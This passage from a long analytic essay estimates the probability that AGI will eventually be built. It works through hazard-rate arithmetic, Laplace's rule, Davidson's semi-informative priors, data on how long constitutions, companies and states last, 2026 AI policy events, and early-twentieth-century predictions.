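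The literature on AI has many trends that people took for laws. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams based a law of acceleration on the rate at which coal extraction doubled, then extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Ray Kurzweil proposed a law of accelerating returns, in which each technology levels off but its successor rises more steeply. His critic Theodore Modis prefers curves that flatten. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population, though he admitted that new data could change the curve. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and rising, so a flattening curve isn't a law either.

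Some of Popper's critics do not accept his distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development are impossible. Even if such laws exist, nobody has produced one that can be used to predict how long a civilisation will keep doing research.

Bostrom conjectures that the capability will come if efforts do not cease. This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper approved of, so it doesn't confuse a trend with a law. To forecast that "AGI will exist eventually", we must also claim that efforts will continue for long enough. We can't check whether anyone will be funding research in 2300 the way astronomers can check the position of the moon. Suppose someone is 95% sure that AGI is possible, 95% sure that the conjecture holds for AGI if it is possible, and 80% sure that research will then continue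 for as long as necessary. Their probability for "eventually" should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 72%, and most of the doubt is about whether institutions will sustain the research.

### What inevitability assumes

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, reach a similar conclusion by comparing the two sides of the debate. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and distinguish those who think this is certain from those, like Bostrom, who think it is likely. They argue that to justify the belief that AGI is coming, a transformationalist must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that people could identify it, that the historical process will stay "relatively unchanged over the long term", and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the outcome inevitable must be certain of all of this. Fisher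 and Severini think such certainty is closer to faith than to science, but they accept that the view that transformation is likely can be defended.

Their list is too demanding for an open-ended claim. Exponential progress matters if AGI is to arrive soon, but slow progress would also get there if it went on long enough. Bostrom allows that history might have produced slow, steady invention instead of an industrial revolution. The doubt about non-biological intelligence also matters less, because philosophers such as John Searle questioned whether a computer could really understand anything, while a definition like LEAP's depends only on how well the system performs. The assumption about history remains, but in its weakest form it is only that nothing will stop research for good. That is far weaker than "relatively unchanged", but it is still an assumption about institutions over an unlimited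 period.

The most common reason for forecasting that AGI will eventually be built is that it would be "too useful not to build", an argument the journalist Garrison Lovely sets out to rebut in *Human-level AI is not inevitable*. Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that they expect superintelligence because companies are openly trying to build it and have strong profit motives, because AI could take over AI research and speed it up, and because no law of physics prevents it. The laws of physics will hold in any century, but the companies and their profit motives depend on present institutions. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book sometimes assumes society won't change as AI advances, although job losses, scams or a bioterrorist attack might alarm the public enough to bring in strict controls.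 Yudkowsky and Soares also want a treaty to shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought superintelligence was unstoppable.

In *On Inevitability* (2026), the blogger Fernando Borretti objects to the word "inevitable" because it covers the whole future of humanity, and he argues that almost anything will happen over so long a period, including human extinction. He suggests attaching a number of years, so that "10-inevitable" means certain within ten years, and denies that superintelligence is inevitable in that sense. By his count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. He argues that a technology that depends on so few people is easy to regulate. He answers the objection that nobody would give up such profits by saying that rich countries have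 regulated nuclear power almost out of existence. He also rejects the objection that China would go ahead alone, since it has as much interest as anyone in not being destroyed.

These are good arguments against "within ten years" but weaker ones against "eventually". The number of companies at the frontier in 2026 could change. A government that wants to prevent AGI has to keep succeeding through every change of leadership and every fall in the cost of computing, whereas the builders need to succeed only once. But Borretti's remark about extinction is a stronger objection to "eventually" than he suggests. If human extinction and AGI would each be certain given unlimited time, the forecast depends on which comes first, because extinction would prevent AGI.

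Forecasters therefore can't claim that AGI is certain, because nobody can promise what all future institutions will do. They can still say that if AGI is possible and people keep trying, people will probably build it. They can also say that AGI will probably exist one day, provided they have accounted for the ways people might stop trying. Estimating how far below 100% those could bring the probability takes some arithmetic.

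### How small chances add up

Suppose that the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year if it has not arrived already, is *h* and never changes. The chance that a year passes without AGI is 1 − *h*, and the chance that *T* years in a row do so is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that AGI arrives within *T* years is whatever is left:

P(within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

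With a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of AGI is 1 − 0.98²⁵ = 40% over 25 years and 1 − 0.98⁷⁵ = 78% over 75 years. The median LEAP expert's answers imply similar chances, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so 2% a year is a fair summary of that forecast. As the number of years *T* grows, 0.98ᵀ shrinks towards zero and the chance of AGI approaches 100%.

The same would happen with a hazard of 0.01% a year, although the chance would then take about 6,900 years to reach 50%. Any constant hazard above zero makes the event certain in the limit. This is the main mathematical argument for "eventually", and it also explains why delays don't change the eventual forecast. If research stopped for fifty of the next 75 years, the chance of AGI within those 75 years would drop from 78% to 40%, but the limit would still be 100%.

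The weak point is the assumption that the hazard stays above some fixed level forever, which nobody can observe. That assumption could realistically fail in at least three ways.

**Something else ends development first.** Imagine that in each year AGI has a 2% chance of arriving, and an event that ends development for good, such as human extinction or a ban that is never lifted, has a 1% chance. In the remaining 97% of cases the next year begins with the same odds. The chance that AGI ever arrives is

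0.02 + 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.97² × 0.02 + … = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) = 2/3

The chance that AGI ever arrives depends only on the ratio of the two hazards. With 0.2% a year for AGI and 0.1% for the final event, the chance is again two thirds, though the wait is ten times longer. A 1% yearly chance of the final event is a gloomy assumption. If it is 0.1%, against 2% for AGI, the chance of AGI rises to 95%. But to be nearly certain of AGI, someone who expects it to take many centuries must assume that the yearly chance of a permanent end to research is far smaller than the already small yearly chance of AGI.

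**The hazard fades.** Suppose the hazard starts at 2% and shrinks by a fiftieth every year, to 1.96%, then 1.92%, and so on. It never reaches zero, but the yearly hazards over all future years add up to only 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. When the sum is finite, the chance that the event never happens stays above zero. Here that chance is about 37%, so AGI has about a 63% chance of ever arriving.

Hazards could fall because research gets harder. Fisher and Severini cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If the hazard started at 2% and halved at that rate, the chance that AGI would ever arrive would be only about 32%. Societies have offset the decline in productivity by employing more researchers, and AI that does research could offset much more of it. But the hazard then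 stays up only as long as someone is willing to pay for a growing research effort.

**AGI might be impossible, or too hard for people ever to achieve.** If a forecaster gives this a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant 2% chance each year that AGI arrives if it hasn't already, the probability that it eventually arrives is 90%. That probability should fall as years pass without AGI, reaching 66% after 75 years.

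| Assumption | Within 25 years | Within 75 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% a year | 40% | 78% | 100% |
| 2% a year, and 1% a year for a permanent end | 36% | 60% | 67% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks by 2% of itself each year | 33% | 54% | 63% |
| 10% chance of impossibility, otherwise 2% a year | 36% | 70% | 90% |

All four rows start from nearly the same chance of AGI next year. They differ by at most 7 percentage points over 25 years, by 24 over 75 years and by 37 in the last column. A forecaster who combined all three difficulties would get about 42% for "ever". By this measure, "eventually" is the harder forecast because it depends more on assumptions that nobody can check.

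### Laplace's rule

So far the hazard has been an assumption. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate a chance from a record of successes and failures alone. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before any observations every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After *N* sunrises in *N* days, the chance of another is (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

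Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If every year since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, there had been 70 failures by 2026, and the rule gives a chance of 1/72 for the next year. If that year fails too, the chance for the following one is 1/73, and so on. To find the chance of failing every year until 2100, multiply the chances of failure for 74 years:

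71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 144/145 = 71/145 = 49%

Almost everything cancels. The rule therefore gives AGI a 51% chance by 2100, without any information about computers, companies or governments.

Laplace's rule also makes AGI certain eventually. The chance of failing for *T* more years is 71 / (71 + *T*), which shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The yearly hazard falls from 1/72 to 1/73 to 1/74, but so slowly that the sum of the hazards grows without limit. The certainty comes from Laplace's starting assumption that every yearly chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely, not from the 70 years of data. That assumption gives zero probability to the chance being *exactly* zero, and anything with a fixed yearly chance above zero happens eventually. The rule would give the same 51% over the next 74 years, and the same eventual certainty, after seventy years of failed attempts at a perpetual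 motion machine.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The rule has a more obvious fault. In 1956, with no attempts on record, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021) tries to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. A "prior" is the probability someone assigns before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson asks what a person should expect if they went into isolation in 1956 and have since learned only how many researchers and how much time and computing power went into AI each year, and that AGI does not exist yet.

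The framework replaces Laplace's assumptions with four choices:

- the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule puts at 50%
- how much weight that starting opinion has against later failures
- the year in which serious attempts began
- what counts as an attempt, such as a calendar year, a certain increase in researchers' total working time, or a certain increase in computing power

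For the first choice, Davidson looks at similar cases, including technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He favours a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 for the first calendar year. In the simplest version, which gives the starting opinion the same weight as Laplace's rule does, a first-year chance of 1 in *X* becomes 1 in (*X* + *n*) after *n* failures. Starting in 1956 and updating on 70 failures gives these results:

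| Chance in the first year | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 3000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% | 51% | 93% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 30% | 85% | 100% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 17% | 73% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% | 48% | 100% |

The opinions in the first column differ by a factor of 500, and the differences are still large in the year 3000. They disappear only in the last column, which describes an outcome nobody could observe.

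The forecast also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' time and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because he expected researchers' time and computing power to grow quickly. Those two quantities also depend on what institutions do, while calendar years pass regardless. If an attempt is an increase in the computing power that developers use, attempts end when developers stop building larger systems, and the chance of AGI stops rising.

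Davidson averages several versions of the model and adds a chance that AGI is impossible, 10% in the central case and 20% in the most pessimistic one. This gives a central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, with a low estimate of 5% and a high estimate of 35%. Davidson calls many of the inputs highly subjective and reports setting the weights, including those on impossibility, by intuition. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the framework from the research group Epoch AI, called the framework useless, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible chance. Davidson replies that the trials need not be real. They are a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI will take, and the results depend much more on the chosen inputs than on the form of the model.

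That is a fair defence of the estimates for 2036 and 2100, which people can compare with other evidence. It does little for "eventually", where the input and the result are almost the same number. Take the version with a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, and give impossibility 10% in 1956. If AGI is possible, the chance of 70 failures in a row is 299/369, or 81%. If it is impossible, failure is certain. The updated chance of impossibility is therefore

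0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.81) = 12%

and the chance that AGI will exist eventually is 88%. Seventy years of data have moved the figure by two percentage points, from 90%. Someone who began with a 1% chance of impossibility would still be at 99% for "eventually", and someone who began with 20% would be at 76%.

### How much of the figure is evidence?

Unlike the person in isolation, anyone who has watched AI improve since 2021 can reasonably give impossibility a probability much lower than 10%, so that progress is real evidence for "eventually". It is also evidence about the hazard for the next few years. It is much weaker evidence about whether the hazard will fade in the 2090s, or whether a later civilisation will give up research for good.

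Waiting would not help much either. Suppose someone today finds the constant 2% hazard, which makes AGI certain eventually, and the fading hazard, which gives it a 63% chance of ever arriving, equally plausible. The chance of 25 years passing without AGI is 60% under the constant hazard and 67% under the fading one, so seeing that happen should move them only from 50% to about 53% in favour of the fading hazard. The gap between the two forecasts would also have widened, because AGI would still be certain eventually under the constant hazard but would have only a 45% chance of ever arriving under the fading one.

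LEAP's forecast leaves the same gap. If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 80%, the chance that it eventually arrives is at least 80%, and the evidence for the first figure also supports that minimum. Whether the eventual chance is 81% or 99% depends on what happens after 2100 if AGI has not arrived by then. In that case, something will have delayed AGI for about 75 years, so conditions in 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen next.

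The gap closes if AGI is near. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, which gives even odds within seven years and roughly matches an expectation of AGI in the early 2030s. Institutions then have little time to change before AGI arrives. The chance that it ever arrives is still 91% if research faces a 1% chance each year of ending permanently, and 99% if the hazard instead shrinks by 2% of its value each year. Good evidence for a hazard that high is therefore enough to justify confidence in "eventually". If the hazard starts at 2% a year, the same two assumptions give 67% and 63%, and a forecaster who still says 99% is relying mainly on a belief that people will keep trying for centuries.

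## How can changes of government, company and economy be built into the probability?

How long people keep trying to build AGI depends on governments, companies and investors, none of which last forever. Researchers have measured how long constitutions, companies and states usually survive, so a forecaster can estimate how many changes to expect by 2100. It is harder to work out which of those changes would make AGI more or less likely.

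### How long constitutions, companies and states last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. The average one lasted 17 years. Allowing for those still in force, they estimate that half are gone by age 18 and that 19% survive to age 50. If the risk were the same every year, 19% survival to age 50 would imply a 3.3% chance of ending in any one year. At that rate, a typical country would have a 9% chance of still using its present constitution in 2100 and would replace it two or three times by then on average. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a similar median lifespan of 19 years.

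Rich democracies are more stable than this. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada that lasted 43 years on average. Those now in force are 105 years old on average. A new constitution is also weak evidence that anything else has changed. By Elkins and colleagues' count, the Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards and stayed authoritarian throughout. Chile went from dictatorship to democracy under the constitution that General Pinochet had commissioned.

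Companies come and go faster. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets from 1950 to 2009, counting a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. A company's chance of dying in the next year was about the same whatever its age or line of business, and half of any group had died after roughly ten years. At that rate, about six in every thousand of today's listed companies would still be reporting sales in 2100.

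About 45% of the company deaths were mergers and acquisitions, and only 8% were bankruptcies or liquidations. An acquired company often carries on inside its buyer, as Daepp and colleagues point out. DeepMind did so after Google bought it in 2014. The survival estimate for 2100 may also be too low. Daepp and colleagues calculate that with a constant yearly risk of about 10%, none of 100 million companies would last two centuries, yet several firms in Japan and Europe have done so.

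States last much longer. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off. Its main dataset covers 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and their average lifespan was about 200 years, according to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023). An average risk of 0.5% a year would give a state a 31% chance of ending by 2100. An earlier study of 42 empires found that the risk stayed constant as they aged, according to Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). Kemp, who compiled the newer dataset, also warns that an "end" may be a complete collapse, a new form of government such as Rome's change from republic to empire, or merely a new dynasty.

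Scheffer left out states after 1800 partly because he thinks modern states behave differently, and he does not know whether the pattern still holds for them. In *State Death*, Fazal writes that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared, but hardly any state has been conquered since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and expects violent state death to return if American power or preferences change.

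The table converts these findings into expectations for today's institutions. It assumes a constant yearly risk that is the same for every successor.

| | Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting to 2050 | Chance of lasting to 2100 | Expected replacements by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 3.3% | 45% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Listed company | 6.7% | 19% | 0.6% | 5.0 |
| State, at the premodern rate | 0.5% | 89% | 69% | 0.4 |

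Changes in different institutions are not independent. Elkins and colleagues find that wars and other crises make a constitution more likely to fall, and the same crises ruin companies and shrink research budgets. A forecaster therefore does better to consider whole sets of conditions, or regimes, than one institution at a time.

### What changed during 2026

The institutions closest to AI can change within months. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy committing it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, and the policy's version list shows three more revisions by 26 May.

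Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Two of these reasons concern what governments and rival companies were doing, so a forecaster predicting one laboratory's conduct has to predict theirs as well.

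Anthropic's policy change probably has little effect on the date of AGI. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and they had thought a pause unlikely anyway. They worry more that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks may use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken theirs. That makes the industry a little less likely to slow down voluntarily.

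President Donald Trump's position on AI changed several times in ten weeks. In mid-September he dismissed the risks as a hoax and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) describes him as recasting the safety debate in personal terms. On 4 October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). By early November he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

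In between, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027 (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. No such legislation has become law yet, but the election result is a reason to give regulated development somewhat more weight than in September, at least for the next few years.

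Physical limits tightened too. In November the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the agency expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding growth back. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and they will not build them all. Such limits can slow growth without stopping it. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (IEA, 2026) had already reported that consumption rose sharply even as bottlenecks tightened.

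### Adding up the regimes

A forecaster can combine all this by listing the regimes that might prevail, giving each a probability, and estimating the chance of AGI within each one. The overall chance is the sum of the products:

P(AGI by 2100) = sum over regimes of P(regime) × P(AGI by 2100, given that regime)

This follows from the rules of probability alone, but the regimes must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. One way to keep them from overlapping is to sort futures by the conditions that would prevail for most of the century *if nobody built AGI*. Otherwise, every future in which AGI arrived early would count as a continued race, because nothing would have had time to interrupt it.

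These invented numbers show how the sum works:

| Regime | Chance of regime | Chance of AGI by 2100 within it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued race between companies and states | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Slower, regulated development | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Lasting ban | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Long depression or war | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **78%** |

Now suppose the forecaster raises the probability of a ban from 10% to 30% and lowers the probability of a race by the same 20 points. The race then contributes 28.5% and the ban 9%, and the total falls to 65%. Each percentage point moved from race to ban lowers the total by 0.65 points, because the chance of AGI is 95% under a race and 30% under a ban.

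Another forecaster, who believes that only technical difficulty matters, might also arrive at 78% by putting 78% in every row. News that made a ban more likely would lower the first forecast by 13 points and leave the second unchanged, although the two looked identical beforehand. A survey that collected the whole table would show this difference. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to this in the eighth wave of LEAP, when it also asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040.

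A serious weakness of the table is that most of its inputs are opinions about politics. Some can be checked against turnover figures, such as the 30% chance of AGI under a ban. If a ban began now, had a 0.75% chance of collapsing each year, and gave way to a race with a 4% yearly chance of AGI, the chance of AGI by 2100 would be about 31%. But if the ban were as fragile as an ordinary constitution, with a 3.3% yearly chance of collapse, the chance would be 75%. If the table used 75%, raising the probability of a ban to 30% and cutting that of a race to 30% would leave the total chance of AGI at 79% instead of 65%.

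To prevent AGI for most of the century, a ban would have to last far longer than most constitutions do. A treaty organisation would probably have to enforce it, and *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. But states might defend a ban more stubbornly than an ordinary treaty if they thought their survival depended on it.

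### Which changes alter the answer

Institutional change affects the forecast only to the extent that it changes the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. If a large company buys a laboratory and its researchers keep their computers, the chance of AGI next year is about the same as before. A new constitution that leaves research budgets alone also makes little difference.

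Even changes that do affect the hazard can cancel out. There are 18 more American presidential elections due before 2100. Imagine that the yearly chance of AGI is 1% under one party and 3% under the other, and that each governs half the time. Over the 74 years to 2100 the chance of AGI is

1 − 0.99³⁷ × 0.97³⁷ = 78%

which is what a steady 2% would give. It is different if one of the two parties will govern for the whole period and nobody knows which. The chance is then 52% in one case and 90% in the other, so a forecaster who thinks them equally likely should say 71%. Both forecasters expect an average hazard of 2%, but the second faces a change that will last. For a forecast about 2100, Trump's successive statements in the autumn of 2026 are therefore much less important than anything that would bind his successors.

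Temporary changes affect forecasts for near dates more than forecasts for distant ones. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is 4%, about what the race row implies, and a moratorium stops all work for ten years at some point before 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 drops from 62% to 44%, but the chance by 2100 drops only from 95% to 93%, because the fifty further years make up for most of the lost time. A change must start before the forecast date to have any effect, so only changes that start very soon can affect a forecast for 2028.

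Lasting changes also affect the probabilities for distant dates. If each row of the table has a constant hazard, the total probability by 2050 falls from 45% with the original weights to 35% after the shift from race to ban. This 10-point drop is smaller than the 13-point drop for 2100, but it is a larger share of the original figure. A forecaster worried about institutional change should therefore ask how long the change would last before asking how dramatic it would be.

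Estimating how much a given change would move the hazard is harder. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to imagine that only half as much of some input had been available over the previous decade. Respondents thought progress would have suffered most if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and least if researchers had put in half the effort or made half the progress in algorithms. They thought halving funding or training data would also have had a substantial effect. If they are right, a lasting shortage of chips would slow progress more than an exodus of staff. But more respondents than Grace and colleagues expected said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress, which suggests that some misread the question.

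### Droughts, earthquakes and shortages

Natural disasters need no separate method, since they affect AI through energy, supplies or the state's capacity. A drought that empties reservoirs cuts electricity from dams. An earthquake in Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would reduce the supply of them. A famine or a run of floods could leave a government with no money or attention to spare for research or enforcing a ban.

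Suppose a shortage reduces the yearly chance of AGI from 4% to 1% for five years and then ends. The chance by 2050 falls from 62% to 56%, and the chance by 2100 from 95% to 94%. If the shortage lasted the rest of the century, the chance by 2100 would be 52%. The IEA similarly argues in *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), its announcement of the November outlook, that the duration of the energy shock will determine the scale of the change.

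A shock does more harm when it hits a state that is already weak. Kemp's BBC article on the study of premodern states, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), describes evidence from the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest. In both, recovery from shocks such as droughts slowed shortly before a collapse. The Pueblo societies went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Whether large modern economies lose resilience in the same way is unknown. If they do, a forecaster should count a drought as more than a one-off subtraction from the hazard, because it would also make the long depression in the fourth row more likely.

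Each disaster should be counted only once in the sum. If the 15% for a long depression or war already includes depressions caused by failed harvests, adding a row for failed harvests would make the probabilities sum to more than 100%.

### The proviso about disruption

Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, assuming that science suffers no major negative disruption. Their estimate therefore covers only the regimes in the table without such a disruption.

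It is unclear which rows the respondents ignored. A world war that closed the laboratories would surely count as a major negative disruption of science, but a ban on training large AI models might not, because biologists and physicists would carry on as usual. In the invented table, the chance of AGI is 78% with every row included, 0.705 / 0.85 = 83% if only the depression or war is left out, and 0.675 / 0.75 = 90% if the ban is left out as well. Two respondents with identical beliefs about the future could therefore give answers 7 points apart, both above their unconditional figure.

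The survey also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, it asked whether one of the best-resourced laboratories *could* build the system within a year if it chose to, and told them to ignore whether it would. This removes another set of institutional decisions from the answer. The forecast would still be correct if a company was able to build the system but held back because of a law, a lawsuit or a lack of customers. A prediction of AI's effect on society has to account for those decisions.

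To restore the disruption, a reader needs two further numbers: the chance of a major disruption before the date, and the chance of the event if one occurs. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a disruption by 2047 at 20%, and the chance that the machines exist by then in spite of it at 20%. The unconditional forecast is

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 44%

If the machines have a 50% chance of arriving without a disruption and a 10% chance with one, a 40% chance of disruption makes their overall probability 34%. A reader who doesn't know how much harm a disruption would do can still set limits. If disruption has a 20% chance and never speeds things up, the overall probability is between 40%, if disruption always prevents the machines, and 50%, if it makes no difference.

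The missing proviso probably explains only part of why the occupations group's 50% date, 2116, is so much later. That group gave a 10% chance by 2037, and a straight line from there to 50% in 2116 passes through about 15% in 2047. For disruption alone to lower the 2047 figure from 50% to 15%, respondents would have to think a disruption 70% likely by then, even if it stopped progress completely. If the group's true figure for 2047 was 20%, they would still have to think it 60% likely. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about science. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in Grace and colleagues' surveys of 2016 and 2022.

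LEAP's question about AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute summarises it, has no such condition, so the 80% may already account for wars and bans, and a reader who lowers it for them may be counting them twice. A reader who suspects that panelists ignored politics can reasonably lower it, but that adjustment rests on a guess about the panelists.

### Regimes nobody has listed

Sceptics can object that no list of regimes is complete. The four rows in the table leave out a world in which one government controls every large data centre and builds AGI in secret, and one in which AI well short of AGI does most office work and voters lose interest in developing it further. A list ten times as long would still miss possibilities nobody has thought of, and over 74 years those could matter most.

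The usual reply is to add a row for everything else. If the forecaster reserves 10% for unlisted regimes and shrinks the other rows in proportion, those rows together contribute 0.90 × 78% = 70%. The chance of AGI within the new row is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the total is between 70% and 80%. A 50% chance of AGI in that row would make the total 75%. With a 30% reserve, the total could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. The reserve therefore measures how far ignorance about unlisted regimes could shift the forecast.

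It is hard to know how much probability to give the last row, which covers every outcome not listed, and people tend to give it too little. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Some people saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. Forecasters know far less about the politics of the 2080s than mechanics know about cars, so they will probably do no better if they set the last row by instinct.

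I. J. Good published a rule in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. A naturalist who has caught many butterflies can estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the total catch. A historian could sort past upheavals in the funding and control of research into kinds and do the same. If there were 20 upheavals and 4 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next would be of a new kind is about 4/20, or 20%. The estimate depends on how the historian chooses the categories. It also assumes that future upheavals come from the same population as past ones, which sceptics of long-range forecasting doubt. Still, the rule gives forecasters some basis other than instinct for the probability they reserve for new kinds of upheaval.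 Since several upheavals are likely before 2100, it suggests a chance above 20% in this example that at least one will be of a new kind.

Reserving any probability for unlisted regimes also limits how confident a forecast can be. If a forecaster gives unlisted regimes a 10% chance, and AGI a 50% chance within them, the overall probability of AGI cannot exceed 95%, even if AGI is certain in every listed regime. To reach 99% with the same 50% chance, the forecaster would have to be 98% sure that the list is complete.

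## How well did people a century ago foresee technology and institutions?

In the early twentieth century, several writers tried to describe the world of 2000 or 2030. Like forecasters today, they could not list all the regimes ahead of them. The century brought two world wars, the end of the European empires, and the rise and fall of the Soviet Union. The original texts partly support the common conclusion that technology is easier to foresee than institutions, though the comparison is less fair than it looks.

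### Machines and borders

In December 1900 the writer John Elfreth Watkins Jr. published "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years" in the *Ladies' Home Journal*. He wrote that he had asked eminent scientists and scholars, whom he did not name, what would happen in their own fields before 2001, and had copied down their answers.

Some of the technical predictions were very good. Newspapers would print photographs of a battle in China within an hour, audiences would watch distant coronations on screens with sound, and a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would talk to his wife in Chicago by wireless telephone. The political predictions were much worse. Nicaragua would ask to join the United States "after the completion of the great canal", Mexico would be next, and many other Latin American republics would vote to follow, because European powers would be seeking territory in the region.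 None of these countries joined. In 1900 the idea extended a recent trend, since the United States had annexed Hawaii and taken Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in 1898. The prediction also assumed a canal through Nicaragua, but Congress chose a route through Panama in 1902.

The table sorts some of Watkins's other predictions, judged by conditions in the United States around 2001.

| | Largely came true | Failed |
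|---|---|---|
| Technical | Heating and cooling without a furnace fire to build; fresh fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter; images of a beating heart; armoured vehicles in war | Electric ships to Liverpool in two days; pneumatic tubes to every home; strawberries as large as apples; the near-extermination of mosquitoes, flies and rats |
| Institutional | Free school lunches and transport for the very poor; exercise as a normal school requirement | A ban on building houses in blocks; an alphabet without C, X or Q; free university for everyone; poor children sent abroad in the holidays |

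Watkins's sources predicted communications technology well but plants and pests badly. They had some success with institutions when they extended school reforms that were already under way.

One forecast in the article failed because whoever made it did not foresee that the Philippines would become independent in 1946. Watkins expected 350 to 500 million people "in America and its possessions". Mental Floss' *Fact Check* calls this an overestimate, since the United States had 285 million people in July 2001. But the Philippines, an American possession in 1900, had about 76 million people a century later. Adding them and the 4 million people of Puerto Rico gives about 365 million, which is within the range. The forecaster was right that growth would slow. As The Saturday Evening Post points out, another century of growth at the nineteenth-century rate would have taken the population past a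 billion.

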